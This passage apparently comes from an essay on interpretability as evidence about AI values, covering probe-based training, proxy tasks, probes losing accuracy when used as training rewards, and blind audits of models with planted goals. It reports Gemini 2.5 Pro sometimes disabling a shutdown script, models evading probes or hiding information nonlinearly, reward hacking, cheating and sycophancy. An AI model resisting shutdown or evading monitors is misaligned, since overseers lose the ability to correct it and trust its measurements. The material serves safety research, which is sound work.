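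Their work on harmful requests involves a harder choice. They used two methods based on internal readings to train Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B that had been altered to stop it refusing. One method lowered the average harmfulness score from about 0.7 to 0.01, but the models then refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With the other, harmfulness remained at 0.16 to 0.19, but the models refused only 2% to 10% of safe requests. A parent and a doctor might reasonably disagree about which model is better. The measurements make their disagreement more precise but don't determine whose preference should count. Booth makes a similar point about Goodfire's method in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, writing that perfect control over an AI would leave open who should have it.

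### Full understanding or checkable tasks

Researchers disagree about how much of this argument interpretability should try to support. Those who want to reverse-engineer models fully aim, among other things, to show that they have measured everything important. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting a model into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

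Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is optimistic about mapping whole networks. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata compares the work to a crossword, in which each solved clue narrows down the others. He thinks it may be easier to map a whole network than to pick out something as vague as deception from a pool of neurons that nobody yet understands.

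If he is right, the fourth premise is much easier to support. thezvi considers the work important but doubts it means interpretability will soon be solved. Labeling each neuron doesn't explain what thousands of them do together, and the few per cent that nobody understands could still matter.

Nanda has moved the other way. Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that he now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on "proxy tasks" with checkable results. Each task stands in for a larger goal that researchers can't yet test directly, such as catching a future model that schemes against its developers. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and felt it had learned little from getting them to reconstruct activations more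 accurately. It learned more by trying them on practical tasks, which mostly disproved the hope that classifiers built from their features would handle unfamiliar data better.

The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve a model's internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

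Critics worry that a proxy task can stop tracking its larger goal without anyone noticing. The team acknowledges this danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a careful liar. The team advises researchers to look for such gaps in their own tasks, but one critic objects that the team doesn't say when to look, who should do it, or how to recognise a proxy that has already stopped tracking its goal.

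The team's leading example, the corrected test scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5, has this weakness. The team presents the scores as a case of interpretability repairing a broken test, but nobody can check whether they are closer to how the model behaves in real use. The shutdown experiment is more convincing, because the researchers used their explanation to predict what a new prompt would do and could see that they were right.

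Another critic thinks the field's goals have become too modest. This critic argues that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who must justify each project by its use may never find the theory needed for alignment. Defenders of the new approach reply that most progress comes from partial improvements, which could greatly reduce the risks from AI without solving alignment. The second view is more practical for a developer with a model to release this year, but she must then give up the claim that nothing she hasn't measured could override the value she found.

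### When the measure becomes a training target

A proxy is most likely to fail when developers train a model to score well on it. Goodfire had already used probe scores as a reward to reduce made-up facts, and Fel and colleagues used a cheating score as a penalty in the number puzzles. Many researchers have treated such training as taboo because a model might learn to evade the probe, making it useless as a measure.

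Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes reply y, and s(y) the probe's score for that reply. The average score is Σ p(y)s(y), and for a small change in the model it changes by about

Σ Δp(y) s(y) + Σ p(y) Δs(y).

The left-hand sum falls when the model writes fewer cheating replies, and the right-hand sum falls when the same replies produce activations with lower scores. Suppose the model cheats half the time, and the probe gives cheating replies a score of 1 and honest replies 0, for an average of 0.5. Training could lower the average to 0.1 by reducing cheating to 10%, or by leaving cheating at 50% and changing the activations so that cheating replies score 0.2.

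Researchers can stop training from directly pursuing the second option by treating the score as a fixed number when they compute each update. Fel and colleagues compared both versions on the number puzzles, and cheating almost disappeared in both. When training could act on the score directly, the original probe's accuracy at recognising attempts to open the forbidden file fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing would give 50%, but it stayed at 87% to 90% when training couldn't. In every case, a newly trained probe was right 97% to 98% of the time.

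The contrast was sharper in the work on harmful requests. The original probe initially rated a harmful answer as more harmful than a safe one 87% of the time. After 400 updates in which training acted on the score directly, it did so only 30% of the time in Mistral, so it usually rated the safe answer as more harmful. A new probe again recovered the information, so the model's harmfulness was still easy to detect, but a developer who kept using the old probe would have been badly misled about it.

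The researchers also computed the score on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training couldn't alter the activations used for scoring. The probe kept working, but with long training the model's answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harmfulness but were useless. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes which averaged over a reply or used only its last token were sensitive to length, and became easy to evade as replies grew longer during training.

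Frequent retraining may not fix an outdated probe, because the network can start encoding the information in a form the probe cannot read. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post that defends this kind of research, names regular retraining as a particular concern. In an experiment with a very small network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the direction for an unwanted input and removed it. When they waited at least 20 steps between removals, the network rebuilt the information along a new direction that a new linear probe could read. When they waited 10 steps or fewer, linear probes found almost nothing, but the network still used the information, and a more complex probe could read it almost perfectly.

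An activation can contain information that no linear probe recovers. For example, let u be the unwanted fact, either 1 or −1, and let c be some other fact, also 1 or −1. Suppose the activation is (c, c×u). When u is 1, the possible activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). When u is −1, they are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two entries gives u, and a later layer can approximate that multiplication, so the model can still use u even though linear measures don't detect it.

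Fel and colleagues conclude that the risk calls for careful measurement rather than a ban, since each kind of escape they found left a trace that a suitable probe could detect. They also say that other kinds may exist and that it is unknown whether the good results hold for the largest models. Several of their experiments used a single training run, and Booth says the models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

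The defence in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* is that training tends to take the easiest route. If giving up cheating is easier than evading the probe, the probe only has to be somewhat robust. This argument fits the number puzzles, where an honest solution was within the model's reach, but it is less reassuring for a task the model can't do honestly.

In the discussion of that post, a critic objects that developers need interpretability as a held-out test set, a check that is never used in training. A teacher who drills pupils on the exam questions can no longer use the exam to find out what they know. The simplest precaution is to train on some measures and reserve others for the final check. The reserved measures also become less reliable if developers keep adjusting the training until those measures look good, because choosing between models by their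 scores has the same effect as training on them, only more slowly.

### Audits of models with planted goals

Researchers normally can't check a claim about a model's values, because nobody knows what those values really are. They can approximate such a check by giving a model a goal and asking people who don't know the goal to find it.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those errors. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it. Their methods included autoencoder features, tests of the model's behavior and searches of the training data. The fourth team had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

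This is good evidence that an audit can find a hidden goal. It is weaker evidence of how much the internal measurements contributed, since the successful teams could also search the data. All the teams studied the same model, so the three successes all involved the same hidden goal. To learn how often auditors raise false alarms, researchers would also need to give them models with no planted goal.

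Work from 2026 found mixed results on how well internal methods detect planted traits. Even the best method was only modestly better than chance at predicting when Donnelly and colleagues' model would add the symbol that marks a suspected test. Hacker Opus is closer to ordinary training, because Anthropic chose flawed tasks and let a disposition develop from them. The researchers knew what they had trained the model on, so the audit was not blind. But a disposition that appears only when a grader is visible would be harder for an auditor to find and describe than one that appears everywhere.

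Goals from ordinary training may also leave fewer clues in the data. Fel and colleagues studied a stage of training that made the open model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. A language model used to check the training examples classified fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, and most of those were answers that training discouraged. The effect probably came from small differences between the preferred and rejected answers across the whole dataset. An auditor searching this data for sycophancy would have found almost nothing, although behavioral tests revealed the change and a probe could detect sycophancy in the model's activations.

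Finding planted goals is therefore only partial evidence that auditors can find goals in ordinary models. If auditors miss a planted goal, there is little reason to trust their report that an ordinary model has none. Finding one shows only that their methods work on a goal that someone could state in a sentence and train into the model on purpose. A goal that grew out of millions of ordinary examples may have no such simple description, and nobody knows the right answer to check the auditors' report against. A closer test would use models whose training went wrong by accident. After developers had established the cause by other means, auditors would investigate copies saved before anyone noticed the problem.
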